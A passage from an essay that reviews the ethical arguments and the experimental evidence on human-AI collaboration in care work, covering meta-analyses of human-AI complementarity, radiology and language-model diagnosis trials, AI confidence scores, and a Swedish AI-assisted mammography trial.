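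A human signature doesn't guarantee answerability either. Suppose a social worker has three minutes for each file and must write a justification whenever she disagrees with the software. She will approve nearly everything, and when a child is hurt, the inquiry will find her name on the form. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame as that part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. *Shaping Our Tools*, a study of algorithms in the professions, proposes contestability as a remedy, meaning the ability of practitioners to challenge a system's output. This helps only if they also have the time and authority to decide otherwise.

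### When the alternative is no care or bad care

These arguments are most convincing when the alternative to AI is an attentive practitioner, but many people have no access to one. Tasioulas cites an OECD finding that only 46% of the world's population lives under the protection of the law, and a backlog of 100 million court cases in Brazil. The University of Oxford's *How concerned should we be about carebots* (2025) describes how enthusiasts for robots in the care of older people respond to criticism by saying that talking to a robot is better than being lonely.

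Pugh answers in a podcast interview, unSILOed's *Episode 626*, that "better than nothing" will leave poor people with machines while the rich keep human practitioners. That would be unjust, but it isn't by itself a reason to refuse the machines. Suppose 100 people need therapy and a town's therapists can see 40 of them. If the other 60 get a useful chatbot, the inequality remains but nobody is worse off. If the council then halves the number of therapists because everyone now has some help, 20 people lose human care. Whether the scarcity objection succeeds depends largely on whether chatbots add to human care or replace it, and Sparrow and Sparrow's argument about wages is a reason to fear that they will replace it.

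They also warn against asking older people whether they would prefer a robot to no carer, because a society could choose to pay for more carers. This is a fair point about policy, but it doesn't help someone who is on a waiting list now.

Bad care is a harder problem for these arguments than missing care, because a human practitioner is already providing it. Thomé reports Pugh's view that AI is ultimately better than a professional only when the professional is bad. But overwork makes many competent professionals bad for part of the day, and clients can't choose to avoid those hours. A counsellor who is too tired to listen provides neither recognition nor a considered decision, so having a human in the role secures little of what Pugh or Tasioulas values. Their arguments support human care of a certain quality, which employers would have to fund.

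### Which tasks need a person

Care jobs contain very different tasks, and few of the arguments apply to all of them.

| Task | Reasons for a human | Reasons for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Someone should explain and answer for the treatment that follows | Naming a disease usually has a right answer, and some patients disclose more to a machine |
| Paperwork | Few, unless the record itself decides what a client receives | It frees time for clients, if the employer doesn't cut staff |
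| Monitoring | A visit may be the person's only company | Frequent visits can be intrusive, and a sensor works all night |
| Comfort | Being seen, the objection to deception, and the carer's own moral goods | It may be better than nobody, or than an exhausted carer |
| Persuasion | The client should have a say in the goal and be free to refuse | Some people feel less judged |

Job titles hide these differences. *New Laws of Robotics* responds to predictions that AI would outperform radiologists. *Humanizing Automation* (2021), a Brooklyn Law School review of the book, notes that radiologists do much more than search for tumours. This other work is a reason to keep radiologists, but it doesn't justify having them search every scan.

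Persuasion is easy to overlook as a part of care because its result can be measured. Pasquale imagines a health app that gives diabetics an electric shock if they haven't taken their insulin after several warnings. The app might get more patients to take their insulin than a nurse would. But a nurse can find out that a patient skips doses because he is afraid of fainting at work, and they can change the plan together. An AI could also ask him why he skips doses, so the objection is to the use of shocks as much as to the use of a machine. If the AI persuaded him by pretending to worry about him, Sparrow and Sparrow's objection would also apply.

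### When a human should decide despite more errors

Some of these arguments can favour a human even where the practitioner and the AI together are less accurate than the AI alone. One reason is that accuracy may cover only part of the decision. An AI might forecast the heart patient's survival better than any cardiologist, but whether a 10% chance of eleven months is worth the operation has no single correct answer for everyone.

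In other cases, an accurate measure exists, but the argument is that something else matters more. Pasquale imagines locking pupils in a room with a computer program until they have mastered it. He would reject this even if it produced better test results, because good teachers also show pupils how to discuss and deliberate as citizens. The scenario is somewhat loaded, since most people would object to locking pupils in. A program that pupils chose to use, and that taught them more, would be a fairer test of how much the teacher's example matters.

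Keeping a practitioner answerable can make decisions less accurate. To be answerable in more than name, she must be free to overrule the AI, and sometimes she will be wrong. In the knee MRI study described earlier, the radiologists' freedom to keep their own answer when the AI disagreed led to a net loss of 36 correct answers. Few patients would accept that loss to have a human read their scan, particularly if a doctor still discussed the result with them, and Meehl's complaint about paying extra for a warmer but less accurate forecaster seems fair here.

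A custody decision is different, because the parent may want a hearing from someone who could be moved by what she says. The offenders in Dhami's study were willing to risk more errors in their own cases. But in child protection, a wrong decision also harms the child, who may be too young to have a say in whether a human judge is worth that risk.

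## Meta-analyses: what hundreds of experiments show on average

Keeping a human as the decision-maker is easier to defend if it causes few extra errors. Experiments have conflicting results on whether it causes any, so a single experiment can't show how many to expect. Meta-analyses pool the results of many experiments and can also compare different kinds of task.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

For their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126. They kept only experiments that reported how well the human, the AI and the two together performed. This left 106 experiments from 74 papers. Many experiments tested several conditions, so there were 370 effect sizes. The table gives the average effects as Hedges' g.

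| Experiments | Effect sizes | Pair against the human | Pair against the AI | Pair against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | +0.64 | +0.30 | −0.23 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | +0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| Human stronger alone | 121 | +0.40 | +2.20 | +0.46 |

Some figures that should match, such as 0.40 and 0.46 in the last row, differ slightly because each column comes from a separate statistical model.

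In the first row, the pairs did better on average than the human alone and better than the AI alone, but worse than the better of the two. All three results can be true at once. Suppose a pair scores 80 on each of two tasks, while the human scores 90 and 50 and the AI scores 50 and 90. The human and the AI both average 70, so the pair beats each of them overall, but on each task it is 10 points below whichever was better. The loss of 0.23 is therefore a loss compared with a manager who knows, for every task, whether the human or the AI is better at it. Using AI alone for every task in the dataset would probably have worked no better than the pairs did, although the pairs' estimated advantage over AI alone, +0.30, is uncertain (95% interval −0.03 to 0.62).

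The other two rows show that the result depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was stronger. When the AI was stronger, the pair closed a little over half the gap between the human's performance and the AI's. When the human was stronger, the pair did better than either alone. Giving the AI's advice the same weight in every case can't produce complementarity, so the stronger humans were probably selective about when to follow it. The seven clinical studies described earlier show the same pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues did not preregister relative strength as a factor, but the difference is too large to plausibly be a chance result of testing many factors.

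The overall average also depends on which tasks researchers choose to study. The AI was stronger in two-thirds of the comparisons. If humans had been stronger in half of them, the overall average would have been about −0.04, close to zero. One reviewer raised this objection in the *Peer Review Information* that Nature Human Behaviour published for the paper, and thought that studies tend to focus on tasks that AI can do well. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge in the published version that the tasks and arrangements in their data may not represent those outside the laboratory.

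### Tasks, years and division of labour

Most of the experiments involved decisions, in which people chose between options or gave a number. On these tasks, the human-AI pair did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI working alone (g = −0.27, from 336 effect sizes). On creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, the pair did better on average (g = +0.19, from 34 effect sizes). This gain could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

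Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks divide more naturally between a human and an AI than decision tasks do. For example, a person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine detail to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the human and the AI each made a complete decision and the human then chose between them, so they could not split the work according to what each did best.

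Only three of the experiments fixed a division of labour in advance, and two of these achieved complementarity:

- Physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI without their input.
- An AI classified the images on which it expected to be more reliable than a person and passed on the rest. This gave 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
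- An AI drafted summaries of online posts and people edited them. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 that people achieved by writing their own.

In the first of these, the practitioner contributed expertise while the AI made the final assessment, which reverses the usual form of assistance.

The results also improved over time. Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, the combination averaged −0.56 in experiments published in 2020, −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in the first half of 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about human oversight of AI, notes that the overall loss disappears in the 2022 and 2023 experiments alone. Researchers may have been learning to design better collaborations, but the type of AI also mattered. Experiments with deep-learning systems averaged −0.02, while those with simpler models averaged −0.59.

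### AutoAnalysis and generative AI

The trend gave some reason to hope that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, would bring complementarity. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published AutoAnalysis, a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI only. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61). For the 171 effect sizes that also had a score for the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

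Almost none of these experiments were in the earlier meta-analysis, so the new result is close to an independent replication. The intervals around −0.35 and −0.23 overlap, so the difference doesn't show that collaboration has become worse. Eight of the 54 experiments behind the new figure had unusual results, and without them it was −0.20. The figures of 0.53 and −0.35 come from largely different experiments. Researchers who measure the AI alone may choose different tasks from those who don't, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't show how good the AI was.

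AI agents did most of the searching, screening and data extraction. The search began with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. An agent then followed citations to and from every paper that qualified, which produced 15,495 records. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, looked for the full text of each, decided which met the criteria and extracted the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes. The pipeline reruns on a schedule, so the results on its website will change as new papers appear.

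The researchers reviewed only 30 papers at each of the three stages, which they describe as a sanity check. An auditing agent built on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 examined another 30 at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted data.

If a random sample of 30 included papers contains no errors, the error rate among all included papers could still be as high as about 10%. Wrongly rejected papers are even harder to detect. The screening agent rejected about 13,100 records. If 1% of those rejections were wrong, it missed about 130 papers, nearly a third as many as the 420 included, yet a random sample of 30 rejected records would most likely contain none of them. These omissions would bias the averages only if the missed papers had unusual results, and nobody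 has checked this on a large scale.

The estimated gain over humans alone may also be somewhat too high. In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains, as would happen if small studies with disappointing results tended to go unpublished. AutoAnalysis excluded preprints, so it missed results that journals had turned down. Neither meta-analysis showed a clear sign of this problem in the comparison with the better of humans or AI alone.

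Experiments in which humans and AI handled different parts of the task had better results, both when the combination was compared with the human alone (p = 0.005) and when it was compared with the better of the human or AI alone (p = 0.031). This fits the earlier hints about division of labour and rests on more data. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and about one in twenty irrelevant features should fall below p = 0.05 by chance. Experimenters may also divide the labour mainly in tasks that are easy to divide. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore treat the pattern as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments.

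### Explanations and feedback

AutoAnalysis also found larger gains over humans alone when the AI explained its answers, whereas explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that explanations may help people only if they can find out whether the AI was right, which could account for the earlier result.

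Berger and colleagues went back to the 74 papers of the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded whether participants had any opportunity to learn. Typically, participants made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice beforehand and without learning the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions that gave such feedback, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. Berger and colleagues then compared the pair with the better of the two:

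| Condition | Effect sizes | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions with feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All conditions without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The loss with unverified explanations is fairly well established in these data, but the gain with feedback is not, because its interval includes a moderate loss. The estimated difference between the last two rows is 0.60, but its interval runs from 0 to 0.94, so the true difference could be negligible or very large.

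The comparison is also correlational. No experiment in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, including each factor from the 2024 meta-analysis in turn, and the direction of the result stayed the same. That doesn't rule out several factors acting together, or factors that nobody recorded. A few studies also contribute much of the data. One, which used beer reviews, Amazon reviews and law-school admission questions, supplied 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback.

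Trial-by-trial results are more direct evidence of learning. Most studies report only an average over all trials, which mixes decisions from before and after people have learned, but three of the studies published results for each trial. Berger and colleagues found that participants came to side with a better-performing AI if they had informative signals about when it was right, but not otherwise.

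If feedback explains the difference, many practitioners will have trouble getting it. A radiologist may learn a biopsy result within days, but a social worker who places a child in foster care never learns what would have happened at home, so she can't check whether the AI estimated the danger correctly. Her employer could instead train her on past cases, but only for the kinds of decisions whose outcomes are known.

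### The baseline of the better of the two

Both meta-analyses use the better of two measured scores as the baseline, which makes pairs look worse than they are because measured scores contain some luck and the higher one tends to be the luckier one.

Suppose a human, an AI and the pair are each right 75% of the time. An experiment measures each score with an error of 5 points, upwards or downwards with equal probability. There are four equally likely outcomes for the human and the AI:

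| Human's measured score | AI's measured score | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 70% | 80% |
| 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |

The baseline averages 77.5% because it is the higher of two measured scores, while the pair's single measured score averages 75%. On average, the experiments would therefore show a loss of 2.5 points where there is none. If the pair were really right 77% of the time, its true gain of 2 points would look like a loss of half a point.

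The bias is largest when the human and the AI are about equally accurate, and it disappears when one is clearly better. If the AI were right 85% of the time and the human 65%, errors of 5 percentage points could not reverse their order, and the AI's lucky and unlucky results would average out over many experiments.

It is probably too small to explain the whole average loss. If the human and the AI are equally good, and each score has an independent, bell-shaped error with standard error s, the baseline is too high by

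s / √π, or about 0.56 × s.

With n people in each group, s is 1/√n on the scale of Hedges' g, so the bias is about 0.18 with 10 people and 0.08 with 50. The bias could produce a false loss of 0.23 only if the typical experiment had just six people per group and the human and the AI were equally good in every experiment. In the experiments where the AI was stronger, it led by about 1.3 on average, so the loss of 0.54 there is mostly real. Where the human was stronger, the bias lowers the measured gain, so the true gain may be slightly more than 0.46.

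Luck can distort the results more in experiments with few test cases. Vaccaro and colleagues mention a study with only 15 distinct images. An AI with a long-run accuracy of 75% would get at least 13 of 15 images (87%) right in almost a quarter of such tests. This luck would also raise the pair's score somewhat, because people see the AI's answers, but participants who stubbornly kept their own answers would benefit little.

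Researchers can largely avoid the problem by splitting their data, using half of the cases to determine whether the human or the AI is better and the other half to compare the better one with the human-AI pair. In practice, an organisation also has to choose before it sees the results.

### What the average means for one workplace

The average effect is a poor guide to what will happen in a particular clinic or school. Meta-analysts use a statistic called I² to estimate how much of the variation in results comes from real differences between experiments rather than from chance in who took part. For the comparison with the better of the human or the AI alone, I² was 97.7% in the 2024 meta-analysis and 93.8% in AutoAnalysis, so nearly all of the variation came from differences in the tasks, people, AI systems and methods.

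A high I² doesn't by itself mean that results differ by much. If a hundred very large experiments found effects of either 0.20 or 0.22, I² could be close to 100%, even though a manager could safely expect an effect of about 0.21. The standard deviation of the true effects is more informative. In the 2024 data it was about 1.09, nearly five times the average loss. If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of new experiments of the same kind would have a true effect between about −2.4 and +1.9. Where individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, those limits correspond to a loss of 24 points and a gain of 19.

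By the same calculation, the pair would beat both the human alone and the AI alone in about 42% of new experiments, even though on average it does worse than the better of the two. Where the AI alone outperforms the human, the figure falls to about 32%. The pair beats the human alone more reliably, but AI would still make people's performance worse in about one experiment in six.

Researchers often give a lower figure, that human-AI teams achieve complementarity in about 30% of cases. For example, Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, cite a 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues as finding it in 16 of 53 studies. Those 53 were actually experimental conditions, so a paper that tested several kinds of explanation could be counted several times. All 16 successes came from two papers, 11 from one, all involving text, and 5 from another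 in which people estimated ages from photographs of faces. The review had also searched specifically for experiments on AI that explains itself. The 30% figure is therefore very weak evidence of how often complementarity occurs elsewhere.

In the 2024 meta-analysis, 140 of the 315 effect sizes for accuracy in decision tasks (44%) favoured the pair over both the human and the AI. This isn't a success rate for workplaces either, since it includes gains that are tiny or due to chance. Berger and colleagues coded all 370 effect sizes as coming from laboratory or online settings, and none from people doing their ordinary jobs.

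Michelle Vaccaro told the MIT Sloan School of Management, where her two co-authors work, that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems perform. She recommended that they measure their own results with randomised comparisons of people, AI and the two together. An experiment that puts different people in each group needs about 300 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.23 standard deviations.

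A hospital with twelve radiologists can't do that, but it can have all twelve judge the same few hundred scans and count how often they correct the AI and how often it corrects them, as in the seven clinical studies. The results would apply only to those radiologists and that version of the AI, so the hospital would need to repeat the test when either changed.

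## Controlled experiments on diagnosis and on how advice is presented

A hospital can learn whether its radiologists and its AI work well together by counting how often they correct each other, but it can't learn why from those counts. Experimenters can look for the reason by varying what the practitioner sees, such as the AI's prediction, its confidence, an explanation or extra facts about the patient.

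### Radiologists, AI predictions and patient histories

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how much professional radiologists gain from an AI's predictions, and how much they gain from information about the patient that isn't in the X-ray. A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely. An AI given only the X-ray can't use this information.

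In the experiment, 227 radiologists read X-rays of 324 former patients at Stanford. Each X-ray appeared alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, trained on about 224,000 X-rays, gave a probability for each possible finding, and the radiologists then gave their own. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays in all four forms, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings.

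The radiologists were judged against five experienced chest specialists. A finding counted as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%, and a radiologist's error was the distance between their own probability estimate and that verdict. Access to patients' histories reduced the average error by 4%. The AI's predictions did not significantly reduce it, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The comparison between histories and AI predictions slightly favours histories, because the specialists had read them too.

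Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%. The predictions helped when the AI gave a finding a probability near zero, and did harm when the probability was intermediate. On average, these effects cancelled out.

The harm is informative because underweighting the AI can't explain it. A radiologist who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, only not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues therefore fitted a model with room for a second mistake:

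log-odds after advice = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds before advice.

Someone who updates correctly has b = d = 1 and counts as evidence from the AI only what they haven't already learned from the X-ray. In the version that best fitted the data, b was 0.26, d was 0.88, and radiologists treated the AI's evidence as if they had never seen the X-ray themselves, which is the correlation neglect described earlier.

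Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance at 40%, and then the AI gives an estimate of 30%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate is evidence for the finding, since it is well above 10%. But it is based partly on the same shadow that made the radiologist suspicious. If the AI usually gives such X-rays 50%, its 30% is a reason to go below 40%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist instead goes up to about 50%. At full weight (b = d = 1), the same mistake would raise the estimate to 72%, so the radiologists' reluctance to trust the AI reduced the error. Training them only to trust it more could increase the error in such cases.

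Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the AI as independent would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and the AI's predictions did increase errors in those assessments. They had not preregistered the model behind this estimate. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which re-analyses the same data, also finds that radiologists underweighted the AI. Individual results varied a lot around the averages, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it.

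Agarwal and colleagues also found that the AI alone outperformed radiologists who saw its predictions, even in the cases where those predictions helped them most, and that radiologists did better without the prediction when the AI was unsure. For cloudy patches in the lungs, the best policy was therefore to divide the cases between the radiologists and the AI. Radiologists decided only about half of the cases, mostly without the AI's prediction, even when a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful. This policy is close to the best one in the fact-checking experiment described earlier, and it also did better than either the humans or the AI.

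The calculation treats one finding at a time, which makes the division of work look easier than it is. If a radiologist has to open an X-ray anyway to check the heart, letting the AI decide about the lungs saves little time.

### Language models and diagnosis

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early trial of doctors using a language model to diagnose whole cases. In late 2023, the researchers gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All the doctors could use their ordinary resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

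In 2025, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, which introduced MAI-DxO. This system has a language model play a panel of doctors who debate a case and decide what to ask and which tests to order. It received short descriptions of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and had to request any further details. For comparison, 21 generalist doctors worked on cases from the same collection without colleagues, reference works or AI.

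The ALLIANCE trial (2026) by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model system certified for medical use in the European Union. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 doctors in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three written cases of rare rheumatic diseases, and that half of the doctors used the software. The other half could use any resource except language models, according to the trial's registration, Veeva's *Evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*.

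| Study | Tools for doctors without AI | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Anything except language models | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Microsoft's MAI-DxO | None | 20% | Not tested | 80% |
| ALLIANCE | Anything except language models | 35% | 33% | 33% |

The first row gives median shares of the available points, and the other two give the share of correct diagnoses.

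In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors with GPT-4 did not score significantly higher than those without it, and both groups scored far below GPT-4 alone, possibly because the researchers refined their prompt in advance while the doctors had to write theirs as they went. The doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations. The scoring may have contributed too, because the final diagnosis earned at most two points per case and most of the rest came from listing alternatives, the findings for and against each, and next steps. This gives a model that completes every section an advantage over a doctor with ten minutes per case.

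The MAI-DxO result is weak evidence on whether AI should assist or replace doctors, because no doctor used the system. The doctors' score of 20% also comes from an artificial situation, because in practice a generalist faced with such a puzzling case would look things up and call a specialist.

The ALLIANCE trial shows why a control group is necessary. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), accuracy rose from 22% to 33% among doctors who consulted the Prof. Valmed software and from 23% to 35% among those who used other resources. Without the second group, the software would have appeared to raise accuracy by 11 points. It did save time, as its users averaged 94 seconds per case and the others averaged 206. It also left its users overconfident, since their stated confidence averaged 57% when they were right a third of the time.

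An earlier rheumatology trial had a better result. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that students with a language model outperformed students with conventional resources and also the model alone. The students with the model spent longer on each case than the control group (505 seconds against 287), whereas the doctors in ALLIANCE spent less time. Perhaps the students checked the model's suggestions and the doctors mostly accepted them, but the two trials also differed in other ways.

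*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies of doctors with and without a language model and found an average gain of g = 0.20. According to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), the updated version pooled 42 studies published up to June 2026 and found a gain of 0.22 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.27).

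This makes Goh and colleagues' result less surprising. When planning their trial, they assumed that scores had a standard deviation of about 16 points, so a g of 0.22 would be a gain of between three and four points. The trial was large enough to detect a gain of eight points, and its confidence interval, from a loss of four points to a gain of eight, easily includes the average effect. The evidence that language models help doctors a little is therefore fairly good, but the pooled figure includes no comparison with the AI alone.

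### Explanations and forced reflection

If practitioners misuse advice, an obvious remedy is to have the AI explain its answers. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested this with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. The study, which supplied much of the feedback data in Berger and colleagues' analysis, used beer reviews, Amazon reviews and law-school admission questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation.

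People and AI together achieved complementarity, but explanations did not increase it. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. This complicates Berger and colleagues' suggestion that explanations work when people get feedback, because these participants got feedback and still did just as well with a simple confidence score as with explanations.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. Their 199 participants chose ingredient substitutions to make meals healthier. Depending on the group, they had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or click to request it. Participants accepted wrong suggestions less often with these "cognitive forcing" designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation. They gave the worst ratings to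 the designs that most reduced this overreliance. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so they may give the least help to some of the people who need it.

Forced reflection suits people who trust the AI too much, but not all practitioners do. In the seven clinical studies described earlier, all the clinicians made a diagnosis before they saw the advice, as one of these designs requires. In the four of those studies that found no complementarity, the clinicians then kept their own answer too often. A design that strengthens commitment to a first answer could make that worse.

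### Confidence that separates right from wrong

An AI can also help people decide when to trust it by being more confident when it is right. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) isolated this effect with an experiment on 110 online participants. In each of 100 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for three seconds and said which of four colours was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and learned the correct one at the end of the trial.

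Each participant worked with one of five simulated AIs. In the table, "separation" is the chance that the AI is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. At 50%, its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| AI accuracy | Separation | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
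| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

The first four AIs were equally accurate, yet people gained 10 points from the first and 25 from the fourth. People using the first AI did barely better than that AI alone. The fifth AI was wrong much more often than the first three but helped people more than any of those three did.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If an AI's confidence separated its answers perfectly, people could follow it whenever it was right and use their own judgment on the rest. With an AI that is right 66% of the time, and people who are right on 53% of the remaining 34%, the total is

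66 + 0.53 × 34 = 84%.

For the fifth AI, the same calculation gives 55 + 0.57 × 45, or 81%. The participants reached 78% with both, so they used the confidence scores rather well. The calculation assumes that people do no worse than usual on trials the AI gets wrong.

Separation is different from calibration, since a calibrated system can still be uninformative. Designers can often fix poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but rescaling doesn't change which answers score higher.

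Organisations may rarely have to give up accuracy to gain separation. Li and Steyvers also examined 102 versions of older open-weight language models and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and separation on one reading test. The more accurate models usually also had more useful confidence scores.

### Combining answers by confidence

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used a real model, so they could not set its separation as Li and Steyvers did with their simulated AIs. Xu and colleagues assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, including science questions, questions about long texts, and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, answered each item 20 times and rated its confidence. Three to five paid online participants also answered each item.

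Software then chose between the AI's answer and the participants' majority answer. Under one of the best rules, the software chose the participants' answer only if their confidence was above one threshold and the AI's was below another. Xu and colleagues excluded the items from one source because the AI got 98% of them right, set the thresholds on 40% of the remaining items, and tested the rules on the other 952.

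The people were right on 49.9% of these, the AI on 68.9%, and the best combinations on 69.3%. The gain over the AI alone is about four items out of 952 and could easily be due to chance. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even always choosing the better of the two answers would have given about 78% accuracy.

The rules fell far short of that because they could not identify those items. The AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the three sets of items about deception, its separation was close to 50%, as it was for the least helpful AI in the dot experiment. The rules left at least 93% of the decisions to the AI.

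*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which studied only fact-checking, had achieved complementarity by giving people targeted help and combining their answers with the AI's. Xu and colleagues therefore tried two kinds of help on the items where the AI was least confident.

The first was to show people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy on 122 test items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. About two-thirds of the improvement came from items the AI got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17 points. On items it got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5 points, which could be due to chance. They also tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

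The second kind of help divided each item into smaller questions and gave people the ones the AI was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions, and did not change on deception. These figures are rough, because each comes from a small share of the 122 items. The deception items illustrate that people can't catch an AI's mistake if the questions it gives them don't cover it. Given a conversation about gardening, the AI wrote questions about gardening, so nobody had to consider whether the other party was behaving suspiciously.

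### From written cases to practice

In a written case, a clinician has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and chosen which facts to include. Goh and colleagues warn that their cases did not test patient interviewing or data collection, and that their result does not justify letting AI diagnose without oversight. GPT-4 scored 92% using a human's account of the patient. When a doctor contributes mainly by noticing something that nobody has yet written down, such a trial does not measure that contribution.

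Experimenters also choose cases with an interesting answer. All three ALLIANCE patients had a rare disease, but most people with aching joints don't. A trial without ordinary patients can't measure how often the software would lead doctors to order needless tests.

The lack of real consequences may matter less than expected, at least in radiology. Agarwal and colleagues' participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for Stanford, and bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. Xu and colleagues' results are harder to apply to professionals because their participants had no special training. Someone with a doctorate in chemistry might catch errors in the science questions that a layperson would miss. Paid volunteers also cannot stand in for a social worker who has known a family for three years.

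A single session also can't show how people change as they get used to a system. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), which covers over 100,000 scans from a hospital system, radiologists initially rejected 30% of the lung blood clots the AI flagged, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have stopped checking so carefully, and we can't tell which from the rate of agreement alone.

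No patients were present in any of these experiments. The doctors in ALLIANCE finished each case almost two minutes sooner with the software, but the trial could not show whether they would use that time to talk to the patient or to see the next one.

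## Trials and records from screening clinics, courts and child protection

Researchers studying real patients, defendants and families can either randomise who gets an AI-assisted practitioner or analyse the records that clinics, courts and agencies already keep. With both methods, they often don't know what would have happened if the practitioner had decided differently.

### The Swedish mammography trial

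In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with screening in which an AI risk score determines how many radiologists read each scan. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of the two methods. In the AI group, software scored every scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The radiologists could see the score and the areas the software had marked as suspicious.

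| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

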